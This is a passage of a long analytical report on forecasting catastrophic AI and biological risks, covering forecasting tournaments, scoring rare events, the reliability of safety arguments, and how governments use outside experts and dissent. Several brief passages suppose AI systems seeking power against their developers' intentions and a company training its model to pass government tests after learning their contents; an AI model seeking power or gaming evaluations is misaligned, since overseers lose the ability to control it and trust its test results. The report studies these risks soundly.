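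The choice of cases matters even more for biological attacks. Most forecasters counted only attacks that had killed enough people to qualify, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions. Counting attempts as well would include Aum Shinrikyo's sprayings and raise the rate above zero. Neither count is obviously right, but a forecast of exactly zero is certainly wrong, because an event that has never happened can still happen.

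Forecasters can also break an event into steps, estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the risk that AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results, sets out his figures for the period to 2070:

- 65% that developers can affordably build AI systems able to plan and act strategically.
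- 80% that they have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- 40% that safe systems are much harder to build than systems that look attractive but would seek power.
- 65% that some deployed systems then do so with great impact, such as over $1 trillion in damage.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 14%. This method lets a critic point to the exact step that seems wrong, but small disagreements about each step compound. Adding ten percentage points to every step raises the result to 25%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6%. The result also covers only the route that the steps describe, so it excludes the chance that someone deliberately uses AI to make a weapon.

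In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probabilities in a structured survey and usually report the median, or middle answer. Specialists may know things that aren't recorded anywhere, but few have found out whether events they give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Forecasting tournaments provide that feedback. The organisers ask many people questions that will have a definite answer by a fixed date, and then score their forecasts.

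### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which Matheny later directed, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited forecasters and submitted probabilities for about 500 questions on world events, such as whether any country would announce by a certain date that it was leaving the euro.

IARPA used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, the score rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It also rewards forecasters for moving away from 50% when they have good reason to.

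The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the tournament's winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to training and some to work in groups. The training took less than an hour, according to Collins, in *Better forecasting*. Each year the project named roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in elite teams.

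The project also pooled its forecasts and moved the result further from 50%. Collins explains that each forecaster has only part of the available information and would probably be more confident with all of it. For a rare event, the same adjustment would move an average forecast of 1% close to zero, which is safe only if the forecasters have different evidence.

The project beat IARPA's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

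Its record against professional analysts is disputed. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. In 2015 Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those from a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded on the likelihood of the same events. The project's best method of pooling forecasts beat that market. But in 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence and pointed out that a prediction market run by the project did only about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the gap may have come from better ways of combining opinions. Trading in a quiet internal market is also different from writing a considered assessment, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the analysts' assessments were.

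The tournament showed that organisers can find people who forecast better than others, at least on questions that close within a year or so and concern the kinds of events that happen fairly often somewhere in the world.

### Experts against superforecasters

Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which tried the approach on much rarer events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments.

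The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar and Williams give these median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
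| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts' biology figures come from only fourteen biosecurity experts in the first survey and seven in the last. The institute also kept the biology questions out of the team discussions because it feared that participants might write down ideas useful to an attacker.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens moved further apart, as the superforecasters cut theirs tenfold and the experts raised theirs slightly. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence confirming their views when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. Participants who commented on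 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave more practical reasons, saying that replies often took over a week, the notes were hard to follow, and people lost motivation. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The two groups disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked them to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. According to Hadshar, the teams also argued about whether an AI system could physically reach people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to kill them, and whether humans would hand over control of critical systems. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people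 with opposing views to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe permanently ruining humanity's prospects by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median biosecurity expert expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050, yet the experts gave a 3% chance to an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The later date explains part of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other causes, such as a release by an AI system, or may not have connected their overall figure to the specific ways a disaster could start.

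The wording of a question can matter more than the expertise of the person answering it. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds (such as 1 in 10,000) put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already considered the subject. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it when the results came out.

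By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

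The experts' better forecasts of AI progress do not establish that they are also right about AI's dangers. They may simply have expected faster change in general. On clean energy, where progress was slower than expected, they were further off than the superforecasters. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no detectable connection with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

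Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such a rule would score very well in every year before a catastrophe.

### A capability that came early

In 2025 the institute published a narrower study of how much language models might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

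Most of the experts did not expect a model to match such a team until after 2030. SecureBio's tests indicated that one already had by the time the study came out.

Taken at face value, the experts' answers meant that the risk was already about five times the baseline. An expert could reasonably doubt that conclusion, because if a model passes the test years early and no wave of attacks follows, the test may measure something less important than it seemed to. That inference is sometimes fair, but it can also be a way to avoid changing one's mind, and the expert's original forecast doesn't show which it is. The experts could usefully have written down in advance what else they would expect to see if the test mattered.

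An analyst using Directive 203's probability scale could call the risk "remote" both before and after this fivefold increase, because the baseline of 0.3% is below the scale and 1.5% is in its lowest band.

The institute also asked forecasters to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, it reported that superforecasters came closer than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result and each other's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the range of opinion narrowed notably. The experiment apparently reduced disagreement more than four months of argument had in the earlier tournament. The agreement may be fragile, though, because it rests on one small trial of models that are now out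 of date.

The forecasters also said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a stronger effect, with language models making novices five times as successful. This kind of forecast is useful to a government because somebody can run the trial.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Suppose a forecaster claims that the chance of an accident is no more than 1 in 1,000 each time a laboratory runs an experiment. If the chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of *n* independent experiments without an accident would be 0.999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000, so it takes about that many experiments without an accident to rule out a higher chance with 95% confidence.

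For an annual risk, that means 3,000 years of observation. Researchers can shorten the wait by pooling cases, since observing 100 laboratories for 30 years also gives 3,000 laboratory-years. But this works only if the laboratories are alike and their methods stay the same. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a clean record for last year's models may be weak evidence about this year's.

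A single outcome is nearly useless for comparing small probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) made this point about two estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, 3% from experts and 0.4% from superforecasters. Suppose someone thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, which is the only outcome anyone could observe, that person should still give the experts a 49.3% chance of having been right.

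The Brier score adds to the problem because it barely separates small probabilities even when the event happens. A forecaster who said 3% would then score 0.94, and one who said 0.01% would score almost 1. A logarithmic score, which depends on the ratio between probabilities, would penalize the second forecaster far more heavily, but it still can't distinguish the two until the event happens.

For its distant questions, the 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. If people with this skill are also more accurate about the world, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But Hadshar notes another explanation, that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent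 a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

Smaller events offer a better test. Someone whose reasoning implies a 1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic should also be able to predict how many laboratory infections or failed attacks to expect in a decade. The pandemic estimate deserves less trust if those predictions are badly wrong and somewhat more if they are right, although the worst events may have causes that smaller ones don't.

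### When the argument itself may be wrong

Analysts often support a very low estimate with a chain of reasoning, such as a calculation or a series of safety tests. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate holds only if the reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

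A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and omits P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose that a company argues that its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing mass deaths in the coming year. A regulator is 99% confident in the argument, and thinks the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument failed. The calculation is:

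0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the company's figure, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the company reduced its own figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Raising the regulator's confidence from 99% to 99.9% would cut the total to about 2 in a million.

Ord and colleagues divide possible failures into mistakes of theory, modelling and calculation. In the company's case, the theory might be that a lack of practical skill stops beginners, which could be wrong. The model might include only beginners, when the real threat is a trained biologist. The calculation might contain a spreadsheet error.

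Such failures are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, despite having every reason to be careful. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

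Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, machines that smash atomic particles together at very high speed. Some people feared that a collider might create a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth. In 1999 physicists put the chance of this happening at a collider in Brookhaven, New York State, at under 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

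The argument had a gap, because it relied partly on the observation that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth or the stars. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and calculated a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to set P(X|not A) too high.

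That quantity is the weakest part of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that people have little idea what value to give it for a collider, and the regulator's one in a thousand has no better basis. The formula keeps a very small number from hiding deep uncertainty, though it doesn't remove that uncertainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is a much better guide to what the physics implies, if the physics is right, than to the actual risk.

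One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. That could be true of a 40% risk, but an estimate of one in a million has very little room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't help AI developers or virologists much, because people have described mechanisms by which AI development and virology could go wrong.

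A regulator can reduce the chance of relying on a bad argument by asking for a second, independent one. Suppose another team uses a different method, also arrives at one in a million, and also has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a million. But if both teams wrongly assume that beginners lack the necessary skill, both arguments fail, and the second adds almost nothing.

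## Bringing outside and varied expertise into government

Governments consult outsiders partly because outsiders are likely to make different mistakes than officials do. Outsiders also know things officials don't, such as how to keep a cell culture alive or how a company trains its AI models. Mathematicians can show how much it helps to combine judgments that are wrong in different ways, and psychologists have tested how well groups use what their members know.

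### Why an average beats most individuals

Suppose four people estimate how many laboratories in a country could build a certain virus. The true number is 10, and they say 4, 9, 14 and 17. Their average is 11, which is off by only 1, although three of the four were off by at least 4.

Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, calls the underlying rule the diversity prediction theorem, as he explains in *Making the Difference* (2007):

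squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average, so it measures how much people disagree. In the example, the squared errors are 36, 1, 16 and 49, which average 25.5. The squared distances from the average estimate, 11, are 49, 4, 9 and 36, which average 24.5. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 1, the squared error of the average estimate.

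We can prove the formula by splitting each person's error into two parts, the difference between their estimate and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts gives the two terms in the formula and a cross term. The cross term disappears when we average over the group, because differences from an average add up to zero.

A variance can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average member's. But the group doesn't always beat its best member, and in the example the person who said 9 did just as well as the group. Page applies the formula to seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the combined forecast had a squared error of 34.4. The best individual's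 was 75.

The formula also covers probability forecasts, because the Brier score is a squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) adds that, for many other measures of error, the average answer still has a lower expected error than an answer picked at random from the group.

Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability. That is a risky guide to recruitment, because a new member changes both the variance and the average squared error. If a fifth person joins the group and says 30, the variance more than triples, to about 77, but the average squared error rises by more, to about 100. The squared error of the group's average therefore rises from 1 to 23.

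Disagreement also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If all four people had relied on the same faulty list of laboratories, and each guess had been 10 higher as a result, they would disagree as much as before, but their average would be 21, with a squared error of 121. If a government consults twenty virologists with the same training, they may all make the same mistake.

### Can a varied team beat the best one?

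Page and the economist Lu Hong made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height. Each problem solver had three step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 12, 4 and 13 would check the point 12 places ahead, move there if it was higher, then check 4 places ahead, and so on until none of its steps led to a higher point.

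A team of ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 did better than a team of the ten that had performed best alone. Page attributes this to the best solvers being alike and getting stuck in the same places. He and Hong also proved that the result holds if the problem is hard, every solver is competent, someone can always improve on any answer short of the best, and the team is fairly large and drawn from a big pool.

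The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both parts in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together will find the best answer and that no single solver always will. The proof then compares a random team, so large that it almost certainly includes every type of solver, with a team of copies of the best one. Thompson noted that ten people hired to paint a house are unlikely to all paint the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm would.

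Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page. In one run, three of the ten best solvers used the same numbers (6, 10 and 17) in different orders, which fits Page's explanation. But when she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the random teams had benefited from randomness, which computer scientists already knew could help, rather than from diversity.

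A reply in a political science journal, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepted that her point about randomness was valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supported her criticisms and proved an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity, for groups with different properties. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated the simulations and found that they gave no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

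Hong and Page's result depends heavily on the random heights in their simulation. A high point gives no clue about the points around it, so there is hardly any pattern for an expert to learn. When other researchers made the landscape smoother and changed nothing else, teams of the best performers won.

This dispute gives governments little reason to prefer a random committee to a skilled one. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* offers a more usable summary of earlier research, in which diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity and ability matters more when they solve hard technical problems. A health ministry should therefore average many people's estimates of the chance of a pandemic, but ask the best virologist it can find whether a particular modified virus would grow. Diversity here means differences in how people think, which Page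 distinguishes from differences of race, gender or age, though he believes they often go together.

### Why groups waste what their members know

A committee may fail to use a crucial fact that one of its members knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

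In another 38 groups, the researchers split the information among the four students. Each student learned all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. They could have pieced together all the information by talking, and the researchers had told them that others might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In one version of the experiment, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

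Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see the best choice alone. One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 94% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

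Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 hidden-profile studies, in which group members each hold some information the others lack. Groups with split information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed groups, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment that cites the meta-analysis. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two other results from the meta-analysis. The amount of unique information a group mentioned had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of the discussion spent on unique information had a correlation of only 0.25. Mentioning all the unique information seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

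Professionals behave similarly. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three doctors two hypothetical cases. The doctors brought up facts they all had more often, and earlier, than facts only one of them had. Officials face a harder task than these doctors or the students did, because their problems weren't designed to have a right answer.

Groups did better when members knew who had which information, or when they had to rank every option. Nicholson and colleagues note that larger groups did no better, and neither did groups that had to answer to an outside audience. In one experiment, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% of groups that started with preferences. The chair of a biosecurity committee could copy this by asking the virologist, the intelligence analyst and the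 company engineer what each knows before anyone recommends anything.

Researchers have calculated that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even if their members shared every fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their first opinion. It helps if members disagree at the start. In an experiment with 135 groups, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever reached the right answer (*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*).

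Outsiders also need time to get to know the people they advise. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did best when each member had different clues. If the same is true of officials, an expert who first meets them during an outbreak may never mention a key fact that the officials don't know.

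### Cleared advisers

The most direct way to use outside experts is to give them security clearances, which let them see secret material. Matheny wanted hundreds of scientists to have one. A cleared biologist can read an intercepted message about a foreign laboratory the day it arrives and tell an analyst whether the work makes sense.

But vetting for the highest clearances often takes more than half a year, so an agency has to choose its advisers before it knows what the crisis will be. It may also reject the people it most needs. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, points out that American security practices keep out many qualified candidates who have lived in China. Such people would have been well placed to judge DeepSeek. SCSP wants agencies to accept more of the risk of hiring them. Foreign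 intelligence services could exploit looser vetting, so the agencies have reason to be cautious, but they also take a risk when they judge Chinese AI without people who know the field there.

Advisers with security clearances can't ask an uncleared colleague to check their reasoning about classified material, and they usually can't publish it, so mistakes last longer than they would in open science. The government can also withdraw a clearance, which gives an adviser a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

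Pay is a smaller problem for a professor who advises a few days a month than for someone who joins the staff. The US federal government's general pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that in industry. SCSP thinks agencies can still compete by offering a sense of purpose, unusual problems and job security.

### Science councils

Many governments appoint standing councils of scientists. Members usually keep their university jobs, which gives them some independence, but a council that meets a few times a year is slow to give advice. American law requires most federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to meet in public, with exceptions for secret matters.

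In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use biology, reviewed two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In December the board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing new evidence, it reversed its position and supported publishing both, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6.

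The board had good access, since members read the papers before publication and received a secret briefing. But it became involved only after the scientists had made the viruses and one of them had described his results at a conference. Its independence was also questionable, because the National Institutes of Health ran the board and had funded both studies. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against publishing the Dutch paper, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the outcome they wanted. Other members said the new evidence had changed their minds.

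### JASON

JASON is a group of several dozen American scientists, mostly professors, that has studied technical questions for the government since 1960. Many members have security clearances. They spend several weeks each summer on problems that agencies send them, then write reports, some of them classified. This gives them far more time on each question than a council member has, but an agency with an urgent problem in October may have to wait until the next summer.

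JASON protects its independence by choosing its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted JASON to admit candidates DARPA had picked. JASON refused and lost its contract, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon ended JASON's main contract as well, and the group again survived because another customer, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, took over.

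A group that is independent of government can still share the assumptions of its own profession. In a January 2017 report for the Pentagon, JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best. This was probably a fair summary of opinion at the time. By 2026 the head of MI5 was discussing the danger in public. He may be wrong, but an agency that relied on the 2017 report would have had little reason to start watching for the danger.

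### SAGE

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is designed to work quickly. Ministers or officials call it together for a particular crisis, and the government's chief scientific adviser, who normally chairs it, invites whichever experts seem relevant. It first met about covid on 22 January 2020, two months before the first national lockdown. Its members could see unpublished data on infections and send their advice straight to the ministers' emergency committee.

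The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was less independent than JASON, since the government chose both its questions and its chair. At first the government also kept the names of the participants secret. The Guardian revealed in April 2020 that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings, and the government published a list of participants in May. Until then, outside scientists couldn't see which disciplines were missing. Two parliamentary committees concluded in 2021 that the government should have let more experts from other countries and other fields challenge the advice.

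In an AI emergency, a group like SAGE would also have trouble recruiting experts, because many of the people who understand the newest AI models work for the firms that built them. Ministers can call in epidemiologists without asking a company, since most work in universities and public health agencies.

### Secondments from AI companies

Companies can lend staff to government. In June 2025 four technology executives, including some from OpenAI, Meta and the software company Palantir, became part-time officers in a US Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. SCSP proposes going further, with exchange programmes and a digital reserve corps, because the intelligence agencies' personnel system generally doesn't reward people for moving between government and industry.

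An engineer seconded from an AI company can be useful within days, because they know more than professors do about how companies currently train and test their models. But the engineer expects to return to an employer with a stake in the government's findings. Someone who spends a year in a government testing centre also learns what its tests contain, and the employer could train its next model to pass them.

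The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, shows how hard it is to judge such advice. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI companies, chaired it. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Matheny. In 2021 it recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Its members may well have believed this was best for the country, and they may have been right. But people whose companies sell AI and computing services would probably have recommended more spending even if it wasn't needed, so their recommendation was weak evidence for the increase. Schmidt later founded SCSP, whose calls for agencies to adopt more AI deserve the same caution.

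Governments can require experts to declare their interests, bar them from judging their own employer, and pay them directly so that their employer doesn't. They can also consult competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic engineers each have an incentive to point out weaknesses in the other company's safety tests. This works less well when the companies want the same thing. Most of them would gain from more public spending on AI, so consulting five companies instead of one would not remove the bias in favor of it.

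A government could also ask outside experts only the questions they are well placed to answer. A company engineer, for example, is a good source on how long it takes to retrain a model, but not on whether the law should require a pause during retraining.

### Open-source analysis

Open-source analysts work from public or commercial material, such as scientific papers, company records and satellite images. They need no clearance, so an agency can hire a specialist almost immediately. Anybody can check their results. SCSP notes that private firms sometimes deliver reports on breaking events before intelligence agencies do.

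SCSP cites a long-standing estimate by intelligence experts that over 80% of the information governments need is available publicly or for sale. The figure is hard to interpret because the rest may include the most important information. Biopreparat, for example, published real vaccine research that didn't reveal its weapons programme.

A government can also lose access to open sources, because people who notice that foreign researchers are reading their websites may move or delete pages, or require a real name and a local phone number to log in. Commercial data costs money and may contain private information about the government's own citizens. SCSP therefore wants a permanent organisation with professional collectors, some of them without security clearances. It argues that ordinary analysts can't do this work on the side, and that clumsy software and excessive security rules have kept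 them from using the public material the government already has.

### Do outsiders bring their own politics?

Many officials distrust outside experts because experts have political views. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited partisanship as a reason for closing its External Research Council in 2025. In a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of American scientists called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. If political views affect their advice, consulting more scientists won't make that advice more balanced.

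Funding can have a similar effect. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large donor concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows, replied that it didn't tell them what to think.

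The usual reply to the objection is that officials have political views too. An agency that excludes outsiders keeps any bias its own staff share and has fewer people who might notice it. This is a good argument against excluding outsiders, but it isn't a reason to trust them.

How much experts' politics matters depends on the question. A virologist's political views have little to do with whether a laboratory protocol produces live virus, and other virologists can repeat the experiment. Her views could easily affect her opinion on whether the government should restrict such protocols, because that involves weighing researchers' freedom against everyone else's safety. Ministers can ask her for the laboratory result, ask several people with different backgrounds how likely misuse is, and decide on the restrictions themselves.

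## How dissent is organised, and whether it works

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for a group's tendency to agree without properly examining alternatives. One of his examples was the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, which some of President Kennedy's advisers privately doubted but did little to oppose. Governments have tried many ways to bring such doubts into the open. Some let people voice disagreement they already feel, and others assign someone to disagree.

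### The methods

An agency that disagrees with an American national estimate can add its own view to the document. For years, dissents mostly appeared in footnotes. In January 1977 George Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence, explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)* that a new estimate of Soviet aims instead presented two general lines of argument, to help readers understand the dispute without resolving it.

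An agency can also set up a competing team, which gets the same evidence as the official analysts and writes its own assessment. A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they disagree with it. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). A red team attacks a plan, a system or an assessment to find its faults. The CIA set up a unit called the Red Cell to do this just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI companies use red teams to try to make their models misbehave, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has called for them in emergency planning.

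Structured analytic techniques are written procedures that make analysts set out their reasoning. In a key assumptions check, a team lists the assumptions its conclusion depends on, such as that untrained people can't grow a virus, and asks what would show each one to be wrong. The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

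Individuals can also object on their own. Since the Vietnam War, American diplomats who disagree with a policy have been able to write to the State Department's leaders through its Dissent Channel. The department's rules entitle them to a substantive reply, normally within 60 working days. Intelligence analysts who think somebody has distorted their work can go to an analytic ombudsman, an official who hears complaints, mediates and makes recommendations.

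### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, complained that national estimates understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. The board had good reason to complain. The 1964 estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, gives these figures in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

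The board wanted outsiders to examine the secret evidence. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put it off, but his successor, Bush, agreed in 1976. Two of the three teams studied Soviet missile accuracy and air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and became known as Team B. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), its job was to see whether "a good case could be made" that those aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied.

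The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) praised the technical teams, which had a real exchange with the official analysts, but was much more critical of Team B. The choice of members had made the outcome predictable, and the team spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it was supposed to write new ones. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and somebody leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

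Team B thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. (The Space Review puts total production at almost 500, but that includes aircraft built later.) *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993) adds that when the team found no evidence of a Soviet system for hunting submarines undetected, it took this as a sign that there could be one. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the team's criticisms were wrong. Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending when Team B described a relentless build-up. Garthoff had helped to negotiate arms-control agreements and Cahn had worked on arms control under President Carter, so neither was neutral, but the bomber count does not depend on their views.

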